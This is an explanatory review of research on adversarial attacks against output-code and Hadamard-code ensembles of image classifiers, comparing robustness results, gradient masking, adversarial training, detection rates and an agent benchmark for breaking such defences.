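| GTSRB | 93.3% (2.9) | 42.3% (2.8) | 81.5% (1.9) |
| MNIST | 72.3% (19.5) | 57.6% (24.5) | 78.0% (13.9) |

On the traffic signs, the 32-bit code appeared to halve the attacker's success rate when tested only with the Carlini–Wagner attack. The attack on individual bits succeeded more than twice as often as Carlini–Wagner against the same ensemble, with changes of about the same size.

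The code forced the attacker to make somewhat larger changes. The new attack's changes were about 20% larger on CIFAR-10, 40% larger on MNIST and 50% larger on the traffic signs than those that fooled the one-hot network. The comparison is loose because Zhang and colleagues report no results for their new attack on the one-hot network. They judged the gain in security minor.

These success rates are not comparable with robust accuracy at a fixed budget. The attack searches for a small change but sets no limit on its size, so 98.6% success does not mean 1.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. On CIFAR-10, the typical change corresponds to an L2 distance of about 0.67, slightly above the common budget of 0.5. Some pixel values may have changed by more than 8 levels and others hardly at all. The results still show that small adversarial changes exist for most images.

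The attack's lower success rate on MNIST may not be its limit either. The rate rose from 64.6% with up to 1,000 steps to 72.3% with up to 2,000, so a longer search might have raised it further. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that it is unusually easy to appear robust on MNIST. The long searches took roughly 800 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card, which is slow but practical for someone who needs only a few adversarial images.

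### Confident wrong answers

Verma and Swami also claimed that their ensembles often assigned low probabilities to their predictions on adversarial examples, and that the examples classified with high probability often resembled the predicted class. If so, users could at least distrust low-probability predictions.

Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results fit the claim about low probability when the margin *c* was set to 0. The ensemble gave the target class an average probability of 0.546, against 0.908 for the true class on unaltered images. An attack with no margin can stop as soon as the answer changes, when the true class still has a fairly high score.

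Raising the margin to 5 increased the average probability of the target class to 0.993, higher than for genuine images. At this margin, every logit must be at least 2.5 on the target's side, so after tanh each output is within about 0.013 of the target codeword, and the decoder assigns the target class a high probability. The success rate fell only from 88.0% to 82.7%, and the typical change grew from 3.0 to 4.3 levels, which is still far too small to make a ship look like a frog. No threshold on the probability could separate these images from genuine ones.

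### Attacks without the weights

Masked gradients give no protection against an attacker who never uses the ensemble's own gradients. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine defences, including Verma and Swami's 32-bit ensemble, against such attackers. One attacker has some of the training images and can ask the ensemble to classify images. This attacker labels the training images with the ensemble's answers, trains a substitute network on them, builds adversarial examples against the substitute and submits these to the ensemble. Another attacker has all the training data with its original labels but cannot query the ensemble.

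The table gives accuracy in per cent under MIM, a many-step attack that carries some of its earlier movement into each new step. It was the most effective of the six attacks they tried on undefended networks:

| Attacker's share of the training data | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, ensemble | Fashion-MNIST, undefended | Fashion-MNIST, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3 | 93.3 | 47.5 | 51.7 |
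| 25% | 59.7 | 41.4 | 13.5 | 19.4 |
| 50% | 42.6 | 28.1 | 10.7 | 19.8 |
| 75% | 39.2 | 22.9 | 11.4 | 18.9 |
| 100% | 25.9 | 22.9 | 11.1 | 18.5 |
| 100%, without queries | 38.4 | 38.1 | 35.1 | 43.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble was less robust than an undefended network unless the attacker had very little data. On Fashion-MNIST, it was more robust by an average of 6.8 points across the five attackers who could send queries. Some of the reported percentages exceed the ensemble's clean accuracy of 89.1%, so they probably count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

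Other attacks gave more varied results. With all the CIFAR-10 training data, the ensemble was 9 points better than the undefended network under FGSM and 3 points better under PGD. On Fashion-MNIST, the difference ranged from a loss of 28 points under one Carlini–Wagner attack to a gain of 27.5 under one targeted version of MIM. Mahmood and colleagues describe gains below 25 points as marginal, and nearly all the ensemble's gains were smaller than that.

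Architecture may explain part of the poor result on CIFAR-10. The undefended classifier was a 56-layer network, while the ensemble's members and the attacker's substitute were all small convolutional networks. Adversarial examples may transfer more easily between similar architectures, whatever the output format. The tables also give no attack budget, so the 22.9% is not comparable with the 57% that Verma and Swami reported. If the budgets were equal, the gap would be another sign of masking, because an attacker without the weights would have done better than one who had them.

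### What the attacks did not test

The evidence against the 57% figure is conclusive, because one successful attack at the stated budget is enough to refute it. Tramèr and colleagues report their attack only for CIFAR-10, and Zhang and colleagues used no fixed budget, so neither result directly refutes Verma and Swami's figure of 92.9% on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. But the graph that revealed the masking was for MNIST, so this figure is not reliable evidence of robustness either.

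These ensembles may have failed even though their members didn't all have the same weakness. One small change can fool many fragile members even if their gradients are unrelated (Derivation 3). Giving the members different tasks may have made their weaknesses more diverse, as intended, but left each member too fragile for that to help.

The tested designs could also be improved. Their bits still shared whole networks or early layers, and neither Verma and Swami nor Zhang and colleagues used adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues say they do not consider the techniques behind the thirteen defences worthless, and that some version of them may improve robustness. Anyone who claims such an improvement needs to test it with a strong adaptive attack. The same applies to other output-code results that rest mainly on standard attacks, such as the 71.6% that Song and colleagues reported.

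### Can software find these attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy worked against all thirteen defences. AutoAttack, for example, runs the same attacks on every model and cannot rewrite a faulty calculation. RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, so it also invites researchers to submit better attacks and adaptive evaluations.

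An AI agent that can read and rewrite code could in principle adapt an attack to a defence by itself. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 51 implementations of published defences, including Verma and Swami's. The agent receives each defence's code and 1,000 images, and must produce adversarial versions of the images within a perturbation budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on these versions falls below half its clean accuracy.

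No agent broke the output-code ensemble. Its clean accuracy was 89.0%, and to break it an agent had to lower accuracy below half that, 44.5%. GPT-4o came closest, lowering it to 62.9%. A version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not lower it at all, and the other agents have no recorded result. GPT-4o's attack was weaker than Verma and Swami's own PGD attack, which had lowered accuracy to between 51% and 60% depending on the code, and much weaker than the attack published five years earlier. An agent's failure to break a defence is therefore poor evidence that the defence is robust.

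The agents' general difficulties fit this case. They had to run the defence, make it differentiable, try FGSM and then extend the attack to PGD. Carlini and colleagues found that the agents never worked out how to repair gradients that existed but pointed in unhelpful directions. Giving an agent the paper that described a successful attack did not significantly help. The agents also failed on all 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that the old version did not have.

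The strongest single agent in this first version of the benchmark broke 21% of the published defences. In a later version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Claude Opus 4 broke 30%, and several agents together broke 37%. They broke 87% of the simplified exercises. All these agents date from 2024 and 2025, so their failures are a poor guide to what current agents could do.

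## How much robustness do separate members and adversarial training give?

The coded ensembles in the last section all shared a network or early layers among several bits. Philippon and Gagné suspected that this sharing made them vulnerable, so they gave each bit a separate network. On CIFAR-10, their best ensemble kept about 26% accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.031, under attacks modelled on those of Tramèr and colleagues. Adversarial training raised this to about 44%. An ordinary ensemble of the same size kept almost no accuracy. A single adversarially trained network of similar size does better than all of these ensembles.

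### One network per bit

Each member is a small network with eleven convolution layers and a single output. The layer sizes imply about 508,000 parameters per member, or 8.1 million for sixteen members. For comparison, Philippon and Gagné also built versions in which two or four bits share the first nine layers, called the body, and each bit has its own copy of the rest. The body holds 98% of a member's parameters, so only the remaining 2% are separate for each bit in these versions.

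Every bit has its own hinge loss,

$$\max(1 - a z,\ 0),$$

where *z* is the output and *a* the correct bit, written as +1 or −1. The decoder compares the tanh outputs with the codewords, as Verma and Swami's does, but leaves out the logarithm that had made their gradients unstable.

The attacks covered 2,000 test images. PGD took 200 steps, each a third of the budget, in seven versions that combined three changes. One was a margin loss like the one Tramèr and colleagues used, another kept the last successful image from any step, and the third removed tanh from the attack's calculation. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that each coded ensemble kept under the most successful version:

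| Code length | Four bits per body | Two bits per body | One bit per body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 26.4 |
| 32 | 3.3 | 11.7 | 25.0 |
| 64 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 23.6 |

The same attacks reduced the accuracy of ordinary ensembles of 6 and 16 networks to about zero. Giving each bit its own body slightly lowered the 16-bit ensemble's clean accuracy, from 88.5% with four bits per body to 85.8%.

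The ensembles with separate bodies are also larger, but size does not explain their advantage. Three of the ensembles have sixteen bodies and between 8.1 and 8.6 million parameters. Under attack, the one with 64 bits (four per body) kept 5.6% accuracy, the one with 32 bits (two per body) kept 11.7%, and the one with 16 bits (one per body) kept 26.4%. By the reasoning of Derivation 10, the 64-bit ensemble should have been harder to attack than the 16-bit one, because an attacker must fool eight bodies to force a tie in the former and only four in the latter.

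A likely reason is that four bits are almost enough to tell ten classes apart. A body that produces four bits must therefore learn nearly the whole ten-class task, and may end up with the same weaknesses as an ordinary network. A body that produces one bit can succeed by learning only patterns that separate its two groups of classes.

The comparison with ordinary ensembles is less controlled because the training also differed. The coded members trained for 1,000 passes through the data with a hinge loss, while the ordinary members trained for 400 passes with a higher learning rate and cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Some of the 26-point gap may come from these differences rather than from the tasks the members learned.

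### How many bits an attack flips

For each attacked image, Philippon and Gagné counted the bits on which the ensemble's output differed from the true codeword, and plotted how often each count occurred. With 16 bits and a minimum distance of 8, an attacker can force a tie by flipping four bits, and flipping eight may turn the output into the codeword of a neighbouring class.

When four bits shared a body, the counts of flipped bits peaked at the minimum distance. The attack had typically flipped every bit that separated the true class from a neighbour, as Derivation 4 predicts for members that first recognise the classes and then group them. With one body per bit, the counts spread out towards the smaller number. The distribution for the 16-bit ensemble with separate members was flat except for a small peak near four, with no peak at eight, so its members seem to have learned their groupings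 at least partly from patterns of their own.

The counts also depend on the attack. An attack that follows poor gradients will flip fewer bits, so its histogram will look like a diverse ensemble's. The plots help explain why sharing reduces robustness, but they are not separate evidence that the unshared ensemble is robust.

### Why longer codes did not help

Whether longer codes help depends on which attack one looks at. The table shows accuracy for the three ensembles with separate members. Both PGD columns use the version that keeps successful images, and the Carlini–Wagner column uses an L2 limit of 1.0, twice the common budget:

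| Bits | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | Carlini–Wagner, without tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26.4 | 26.6 | 27.0 |
| 32 | 31.4 | 25.0 | 20.9 |
| 64 | 34.0 | 23.6 | 16.3 |

The longer codes appear better under cross-entropy, but this advantage disappears under the margin loss. Longer codes have larger class scores, since a perfect output scores 64 for the true class with a 64-bit code and 16 with a 16-bit code. Softmax turns the longer code's larger lead into a probability that a computer rounds to exactly 1, which loses part of the gradient. The margin loss doesn't have this problem. Each figure has a standard error of about one percentage point, so 16 and 32 bits are roughly level under PGD, but the decline under Carlini–Wagner is too large to be chance.

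At all three code lengths, an attacker can force a tie by fooling a quarter of the members. Philippon and Gagné credit the 16-bit code's result to its more dissimilar columns, which is one possible explanation. Another is that extra members repeat the weaknesses of the existing ones no matter how different their tasks are, much as shared noise limits a code's effective distance.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations, because a longer code does not need to have similar columns. **Derivation 14:** there is a 31-bit code for ten classes in which any two codewords differ in exactly 16 bits and any two columns have a separation of at least 3.

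The code can be built by giving each of the ten classes a different four-bit label, using every string except 0000, 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000 and 1111. Labels are added bit by bit without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0, and all ten add up to 0000. A column is allowed only if the labels of the classes in its 1-group also add up to 0000. Any two allowed columns differ in at least three classes, because the labels of the classes where they differ must add up to 0000, which is impossible for one non-zero label or two different labels. The rule allows 64 columns, made up of the two constant columns and 31 complementary pairs. Taking one column from each pair gives the code. Any two classes get different bits in half of the 64 columns, and therefore in 16 of the code's 31.

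If an ensemble with this code beat the 16-bit ensemble under the margin loss, similar columns would have been the problem. If it did no better, adding members alone would seem to help little.

### A smaller gain on Fashion-MNIST

On Fashion-MNIST, with a budget of 0.06, the 16-bit ensemble with separate members kept 29.0% accuracy under the strongest version of PGD, compared with 10.5% for sixteen ordinary networks. Under Carlini–Wagner with an L2 limit of 1.5, the figures were 15.8% and 5.1%. Sharing a body reduced accuracy less than on CIFAR-10. With 32 bits, accuracy under PGD was 20.9% with four bits per body, 26.8% with two and 28.5% with one.

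Philippon and Gagné suggest that members can find more varied patterns in complex images, and leave the question to later work. The experiments also differed in other ways, as the Fashion-MNIST members had far fewer filters per layer and trained for 60 passes through the data. The smaller gain may therefore have little to do with Fashion-MNIST's simpler images.

### Is the remaining robustness real?

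Philippon and Gagné argue that gradient masking plays little or no part in these results, because PGD with the margin loss reduces every ensemble's accuracy to about 0% at a budget of 0.08. This evidence is weak, like the similar evidence Verma and Swami offered earlier. The attack could reduce accuracy to 0% at 0.08 even if the true accuracy at 0.031 were also zero.

Many-step attacks beat FGSM, so the most obvious sign of gradient masking is absent. FGSM left the 16-bit ensemble with 67.9% accuracy, and plain PGD left it with 41.1%. Keeping any adversarial example that PGD found along the way lowered this to 26.4%, so on about 15% of the images, PGD had found one and then moved away from it. The same change made a difference of only 0.1 points for an ordinary ensemble of six networks. Steps of a third of the perturbation budget may be too large for the coded ensemble, and an attack that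 shortens its steps as it goes could find more adversarial examples.

Tanh also kept the Carlini–Wagner attack from finding some adversarial examples. Removing it raised the attack's success rate by 1 to 4 points against all nine coded ensembles on CIFAR-10.

The decoder cannot explain the whole effect of separate bodies, though. The ensembles with shared bodies had the same decoder and loss, and the attack still worked well on them, reducing the 16-bit ensemble's accuracy to 1.4%. If masking explains the other 25 points, it must come from the one-bit members.

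Philippon and Gagné left out several standard attacks. They did not run AutoAttack, which includes a search that needs no gradients, or try adversarial examples transferred from other networks. Their attacks were untargeted, so any wrong class counted as a success, and they describe no restarts, although targeted attacks and restarts had helped to break Verma and Swami's ensemble. They also report accuracy separately for each attack. Accuracy would be at most 26.4% if an image counted as correct only when every attack failed on it.

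High accuracy under AutoAttack alone would not show that a defence is robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) tested a defence that combines predictions from several layers of one network, which receives noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8%. Zhang and colleagues then built adversarial images against a simpler version of the model, with a plain average in place of its unusual voting rule. They also averaged the gradient over many random runs and used more attack steps. Accuracy fell to about 11%.

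Zhang and colleagues also used a test that would suit coded ensembles better than the plot at 0.08. The tester retrains the last layer so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. Any failure to find one is therefore due to a weakness in the attack. The attack in the original evaluation found one only 60% of the time. Attackers also make mistakes. An earlier version of the same report overstated the damage because a bug allowed changes up to ten times too large.

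### Attacking each member or the whole ensemble

A coded ensemble offers two ways to make adversarial examples for training. Song and colleagues attacked the decoder's output and trained every member on the resulting images. Philippon and Gagné attacked each member's single output with PGD on the hinge loss, so that every member trained on images altered to flip its own bit.

They expected their method to teach the members more because an attack on a 16-bit ensemble needs to fool only four members, so the other twelve train on images that were not altered to fool them. By Derivation 9, an attack aimed at a target eight bits away puts no pressure on the other eight members.

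The table gives accuracy for the 16-bit ensemble with separate members. "Robust accuracy" is the lower of two results, from PGD with cross-entropy and with the margin loss, both keeping successful images:

| Attack during training | PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 85.8 | 26.4 |
| On each member | 2 | 80.7 | 41.6 |
| On each member | 5 | 75.2 | 44.2 |
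| On the whole ensemble | 2 | 80.5 | 34.2 |
| On the whole ensemble | 5 | 78.2 | 36.4 |
| On the whole ensemble | 10 | 77.5 | 34.8 |

With two attack steps, adversarial training against each member gave 7.4 points more robust accuracy than training against the whole ensemble, at the same clean accuracy. With five steps, the gain was 7.8 points, but clean accuracy was 3 points lower. Two-step training against the members also beat ten-step training against the ensemble. It took about a quarter of the computation, because both methods run every member once per step.

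Research on ordinary ensembles, however, favours attacking and training the members together. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of large networks on CIFAR-10. A pair attacked and trained as one model was more robust than two networks adversarially trained separately and then combined, and more robust than a single wider network with about the same number of parameters. In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that attacking each member separately overlooks the weaknesses of the ensemble as a whole.

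The two findings are compatible. The members of an ordinary ensemble all learn the same task, so a change to the input that fools their average usually pushes most of them towards the wrong answer, and each gets a relevant training example. In a coded ensemble, half the members may get no relevant example. Grefenstette and colleagues also computed the training loss on the averaged output, which lets members compensate for one another, whereas each member of the coded ensemble has its own loss.

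The evidence for member-level training is limited to one code length, one dataset and two closely related attacks, neither of which is an L2 attack. Forcing every member to resist its own worst attack may also be more than the ensemble needs, which would explain the lower clean accuracy after five steps.

### Other defences at the same budget

The best single networks do far better. In April 2026, the top-ranked model on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was a very large convolutional network with 73.7% robust and 93.7% clean accuracy. The model with the 75.28% reported earlier ranked second, because an attack adapted to its design lowers that figure to 73.1%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.8% clean accuracy for a large vision transformer that is not on the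 leaderboard.

Much of this lead comes from extra training data. The top network on RobustBench trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the 50,000 real ones in CIFAR-10, while Philippon and Gagné used only real images. Wu and colleagues measured the effect by training a smaller transformer on different mixtures of real and synthetic images. With real images only, its accuracy was 77.2% on clean images and 56.9% under 40 steps of PGD. With nine synthetic images for every real one, its accuracy rose to 94.4% and 73.8%.

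The models differ just as much in computation. Wu and colleagues report that WideResNet-70-16, a common architecture near the top of the leaderboard, needs 38.8 billion operations per image. Sixteen of Philippon and Gagné's members need about 1 billion multiplications, calculated from their layers.

Smaller networks without extra data therefore make a fairer comparison, and two recent ensemble defences belong in it. Jung and Song (2025), in *Two is Better than One*, start from one adversarially trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. They prune it in several ways, which means removing the connections that matter least by different measures, and combine the pruned copies. Li and colleagues train three ResNet-20s, which are much smaller despite the name, on attacks against the whole ensemble. When they train one member, they give extra weight to images on which the other two disagree.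 The table covers CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 or 8/255:

| Defence | Parameters (millions) | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit code, no adversarial training (Philippon and Gagné) | 8.1 | none | 85.8 | 26.4 | adapted PGD |
| 16-bit code, five-step attacks on each member (Philippon and Gagné) | 8.1 | none | 75.2 | 44.2 | adapted PGD |
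| One ResNet-18 (Jung and Song) | 11.2 | none | 87.1 | 48.0 | AutoAttack |
| Pruned ensemble (Jung and Song) | 2.2 | none | 86.1 | 48.1 | AutoAttack |
| Three ResNet-20s (Li and colleagues) | about 0.8 | none | 85.7 | 51.8 | AutoAttack |
| Best ResNet-18 without extra data (RobustBench) | about 11 | none | 85.7 | 52.5 | AutoAttack |
| Best 18-layer network with extra data (RobustBench) | about 11 | 100 million | 87.4 | 58.5 | AutoAttack |

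The coded ensemble with adversarial training is 8 points lower in robust accuracy and more than 10 points lower in clean accuracy than the best ResNet-18 trained without extra data, even though it was tested against a weaker set of attacks. It is close to the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, for which RobustBench lists 44.0% robust and 87.1% clean accuracy.

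The difference in attacks probably makes the code look more robust than it is. Li and colleagues compared their own method with six other ensemble defences and found that accuracy was between 3 and 10 points lower under AutoAttack than under 20 steps of PGD. Philippon and Gagné used stronger attacks than that PGD, so AutoAttack might reduce their ensemble's accuracy by less.

The results for the other ensembles also call for some caution. The pruned ensemble adds members one at a time and stops when its prediction seems reliable. In a less heavily pruned version, this rule raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.8% to 52.4%. The stopping decision isn't smooth, so some of the gain may be gradient masking. The result for three ResNet-20s is surprisingly high for such small networks, and most of it comes from ordinary adversarial training. The ensemble had 56.4% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD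 without the extra weighting, and the full method raised this to 59.3%.

Near the top of the RobustBench leaderboard, ensembles are used to raise clean accuracy rather than robustness. MixedNUTS, ranked sixth, combines a large adversarially trained network with an accurate but undefended one, and has 69.7% robust and 95.2% clean accuracy. Single networks trained with the same amount of synthetic data have about 71% robust and 93% clean accuracy, so the second network raises clean accuracy by about two points and lowers robust accuracy by about one.

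Some recent ensembles have provable robustness. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) trains five networks on images with different amounts of random noise and certifies the ensemble by randomized smoothing. Its best version has a certified accuracy of 25% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 1.0. Philippon and Gagné's 16-bit ensemble, without adversarial training, kept 27.0% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack at the same L2 limit. A stronger attack could lower that figure, whereas the certified 25% holds for every attack within the radius. Certification lowers the ensemble's clean accuracy, which is about 70% at that noise level.

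Sadig and colleagues also report that attacks succeeded only 46% of the time at an L-infinity budget of 0.03. They attacked one member at a time, so the result measures how well attacks transfer between members. A white-box attacker would target all five together.

### The cost of one network per bit

Using sixteen small networks is practical for ten classes. With more classes, the number of networks needed depends on how far apart the codewords must be. If every two codewords differ in at least half their bits, a code for *M* classes needs at least *M*/2 bits (**Derivation 15**).

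Two such codewords, written with +1s and −1s, have a dot product of zero or less. In *N* dimensions, at most 2*N* nonzero vectors can have pairwise dot products that are all zero or less, so *M* is at most 2*N*.

The table shows this minimum next to the ratio in Philippon and Gagné's main ensemble, which has 1.6 members per class. The parameter counts assume that members keep their present size:

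| Classes | Fewest members | Parameters (millions) | Members at 1.6 per class | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 16 | 8.1 |
| 43 (GTSRB) | 22 | 11 | 69 | 35 |
| 100 | 50 | 25 | 160 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 254 | 1,600 | 813 |

The last row is optimistic. Problems with 1,000 classes usually have larger images, and a member that sorts 1,000 classes into two arbitrary groups needs more capacity than one that sorts ten. If each member were the size of a ResNet-18, 500 of them would have 5.6 billion parameters.

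Running time grows in proportion to the number of members unless they run in parallel. Sadig and colleagues found that one network took 33 seconds to process 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, while their ensemble of five took 162 seconds. Training is easier to run in parallel because the members train separately, but it still takes a long time. The sixteen coded members made 16,000 passes through the data in total before any adversarial training, compared with 6,400 for sixteen ordinary networks. Adversarial training with five-step attacks multiplies the work by about six.

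An ensemble would need far fewer members if its codewords were closer together. The Gilbert–Varshamov bound from coding theory guarantees that a 53-bit code with a minimum distance of 14 exists for 1,000 classes. But an attacker could then force a tie by fooling 7 of the 53 members, or 13%, instead of the 25% that Philippon and Gagné's code requires.

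## Can the spare bits reveal an attack?

An ensemble can reject an image instead of assigning it a class. If its output is not the codeword of any class, at least one member must be wrong, and the ensemble can leave the decision to a person or another system. A code can detect more wrong bits this way than it can correct.

### Detection against correction

With *d* = 8, a code can correct three wrong bits. If the ensemble instead accepts only exact codewords, it can detect up to seven. Any wrong codeword differs from the true one in at least *d* positions, so an output with 1 to *d* − 1 wrong bits cannot be a codeword, and the ensemble rejects it.

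A compromise is to accept any output within *c* bits of a codeword, where *c* is at most (*d* − 1)/2, and reject the rest. **Derivation 16:** such an ensemble never returns a wrong class while at most *d* − *c* − 1 bits are wrong. An output with *e* wrong bits differs from every wrong codeword in at least *d* − *e* bits. The ensemble returns a wrong class only if the output is within *c* bits of a wrong codeword, so at least *d* − *c* bits must be wrong.

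The table applies this to a 16-bit code with *d* = 8. The last two columns give the share of clean images that the ensemble would reject if its members erred independently on 5% or 10% of them:

| Errors corrected (*c*) | Wrong bits that always cause rejection | Fewest wrong bits for a wrong class | Clean images rejected, 5% member error | Clean images rejected, 10% member error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
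| 0 | 1 to 7 | 8 | 56% | 81% |
| 1 | 2 to 6 | 7 | 19% | 49% |
| 2 | 3 to 5 | 6 | 4% | 21% |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.7% | 7% |

Pure detection therefore rejects many genuine images unless the members are almost perfect. Real members tend to err on the same hard images, which would lower the figures in the first row and could raise those in the last. Adversarial training would lead to more of these rejections, as it would for Shi and colleagues' ensemble. Rejection also gives attackers an easier target, because making the ensemble refuse a genuine image takes only *c* + 1 wrong bits.

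*Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) proposes this kind of compromise for output-code ensembles, using a family of codes that includes the Hadamard codes. It points out that Verma and Swami, and also Song and colleagues, discussed error correction but did not actively use it to classify images. Their soft decoders always choose the best-matching class, however poor the match.

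### Why an exact codeword escapes

A 16-bit code for ten classes accepts only 11% of the 65,536 possible outputs, even when it corrects three errors. Random outputs would rarely be accepted, but an attacker can aim for a particular codeword. If the output matches that codeword exactly, no rule based on the output alone can distinguish it from a correct answer.

To reach a codeword 8 bits away, an attacker must fool eight members, rather than the four that force a tie, and leave the other eight bits unchanged. If we ignore the second requirement, the perturbation must be 41% larger when the members' gradients are unrelated, but only 5% larger when the cosine between them is 0.5 (Derivation 3). If members recognise the classes before grouping them, the perturbation doesn't need to be any larger (Derivation 4). The high-confidence adversarial examples that Zhang and colleagues built were already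 very close to the target codeword.

Fully separate members might make it harder for an attack to land on a codeword. Philippon and Gagné's attacks on a 16-bit ensemble with one network per bit rarely flipped all eight bits that separate two codewords, so a strict rejection rule would have caught many of the resulting images. But those attacks only had to change the predicted class, which can take fewer than eight flips. A fair test would require the attack to land on a codeword.

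### An earlier Hadamard defence

Some defences use a Hadamard code with a single network. *Hadamard's Defense Against Adversarial Examples* (Hoyos, Ruiz and Chávez, 2021) proposes one that corrects errors and never rejects an image. Hoyos Ibarra's doctoral thesis, *Ataques adversarios a sistemas de visión* (2022), describes the method in detail. The network learns to output codewords by minimising the squared error, and the decoder picks the codeword nearest to the output. On Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 64 classes, clean accuracy was up to about 3 percentage points lower than with one-hot outputs.

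The coded networks stayed more accurate than undefended ones under most of the attacks. They also usually beat defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened probabilities. The thesis calls distillation the best defence in the literature, although the Carlini–Wagner attack had broken it years earlier. All the attacks came from a standard software library and used its default settings.

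Two details suggest that the code itself added little. On Mini-ImageNet, Hoyos Ibarra kept a pretrained network's features fixed and trained only the final classifying layers. If those layers amount to a single linear layer, the proof in *HiER-BLS* that a Hadamard code changes no decisions applies, and the gain may come from the change of loss function. Measured robustness also rose in several tests when the codeword values changed from 0 and 1 to −25 and 25. Widening the values this way, like repeating every output, should not make the network harder to fool, because the gradients grow along with the distances between codewords.

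### Inconsistent bits in road scenes

*Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues, 2026) uses a Hadamard code to detect attacks rather than correct them. It applies the code to semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and to object detection, which draws a box around each object and names it. One network produces all the bits for each pixel or object, so the method is not an ensemble.

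Each bit is the network's estimate of the probability that the class belongs to that column's 1-group. The bits are consistent if a single set of class probabilities explains them all. The detector measures how far they are from this, in three steps:

1. Rescale the *N* outputs to run from −1 to 1, and call the result **h**. For each class *k*, compute the score *q_k* = (**h** · **C**_k)/*N*.
2. Find the valid probabilities *p* closest to these scores. They must not be negative, and they must add up to 1.
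3. Add up the absolute differences |*p_k* − *q_k*|. This sum is the error for that pixel or object.

Suppose a network using a 16-bit code for ten classes outputs a codeword with one bit flipped. The true class scores 0.875, and in a typical case five other classes score 0.125 and four score −0.125. The closest valid probabilities are about 0.79 for the true class, 0.04 for each of the five and 0 for the rest, so the error is 1.0, compared with 0 for a perfect codeword. Computing the error needs only one pass through the network and adds almost no computation.

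Any weighted mixture of codewords also has an error of 0 (Derivation 17). The codewords are at right angles, so the scores equal the weights of the mixture, which are already valid probabilities. This is useful on clean images, because an output split between car and truck does not raise an alarm. But an attack that moves the output in a straight line from one codeword to another also produces no error at any point.

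Some inconsistencies also have no effect on the error. Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, has 19 classes, so the shortest suitable Hadamard code has 32 bits. The detector reduces these 32 outputs to 19 scores, so it misses any disagreement that leaves the scores unchanged.

Clean images with many uncertain pixels tend to have larger errors, so a simple average over the image can cause false alarms. Görnhardt and colleagues therefore tested two refinements, both trained only on clean images. In the first, a small network predicts the usual error for a given level of confidence, and the score measures how unusual the image's deviations from that prediction are. In the second, the network predicts a threshold that 85% of errors should stay below, and the score is the share of pixels or objects whose errors exceed it.

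### Detection rates

The segmentation attacks were FGSM, ten steps of PGD, and the Metzen attack, which changes the label of cars to a neighbouring class and tries to preserve everything else. The object-detection attacks made objects vanish, invented objects, mislabelled objects or raised the overall loss. Both tasks also included two kinds of random noise. Strengths went up to 16, apparently on a scale of 0 to 255.

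The table gives results for the better refinement on each task, combining all strengths. The first measure, AuROC, is the chance that a random altered image scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. The second is the share of altered images detected when the threshold allows false alarms on 5% of clean images:

| Task | Change to the image | AuROC | Detected at 5% false alarms |
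|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, Cityscapes | FGSM | 95.9% | 79.3% |
| | PGD | 96.1% | 82.5% |
| | Metzen | 75.9% | 31.9% |
| | Gaussian noise | 68.5% | 32.9% |
| | Salt-and-pepper noise | 64.4% | 30.0% |
| Object detection, Pascal VOC | Invented objects | 94.7% | 83.9% |
| | Wrong names | 93.8% | 81.9% |
| | Vanishing objects | 70.6% | 1.7% |
| | Gaussian noise | 50.2% | 5.2% |

The detector works best against attacks that disrupt the whole output. It is much weaker against the Metzen attack, which changes one class, and almost useless at this threshold against attacks that make objects vanish. Görnhardt and colleagues explain that strong vanishing attacks make the network confident that objects are background, which is a consistent answer. Most of the noise the detector missed was too weak to harm the network's performance. A false-alarm rate of 5% is high for a vehicle, because a camera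 taking 30 images a second would cause one or two false alarms every second.

Across all changes to Cityscapes images, the new detector reached an AuROC of 80.2%. Detectors based on the uncertainty of an ordinary network's predictions reached about 71.5%, and one trained on FGSM images reached 74.8%. Feature squeezing, which compares predictions for the original image and simplified copies, reached 80.7% but needed three times the computation. On Pascal VOC, the new detector reached 74.4% and feature squeezing 69.8%.

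The code accounts for less than half of the gain over an ordinary network. In a test with another segmentation network, the uncertainty detector scored 72.5%. Measuring inconsistency among one-hot outputs, without a Hadamard code, raised the score to 76.9%, and adding the code raised it to 80.4%.

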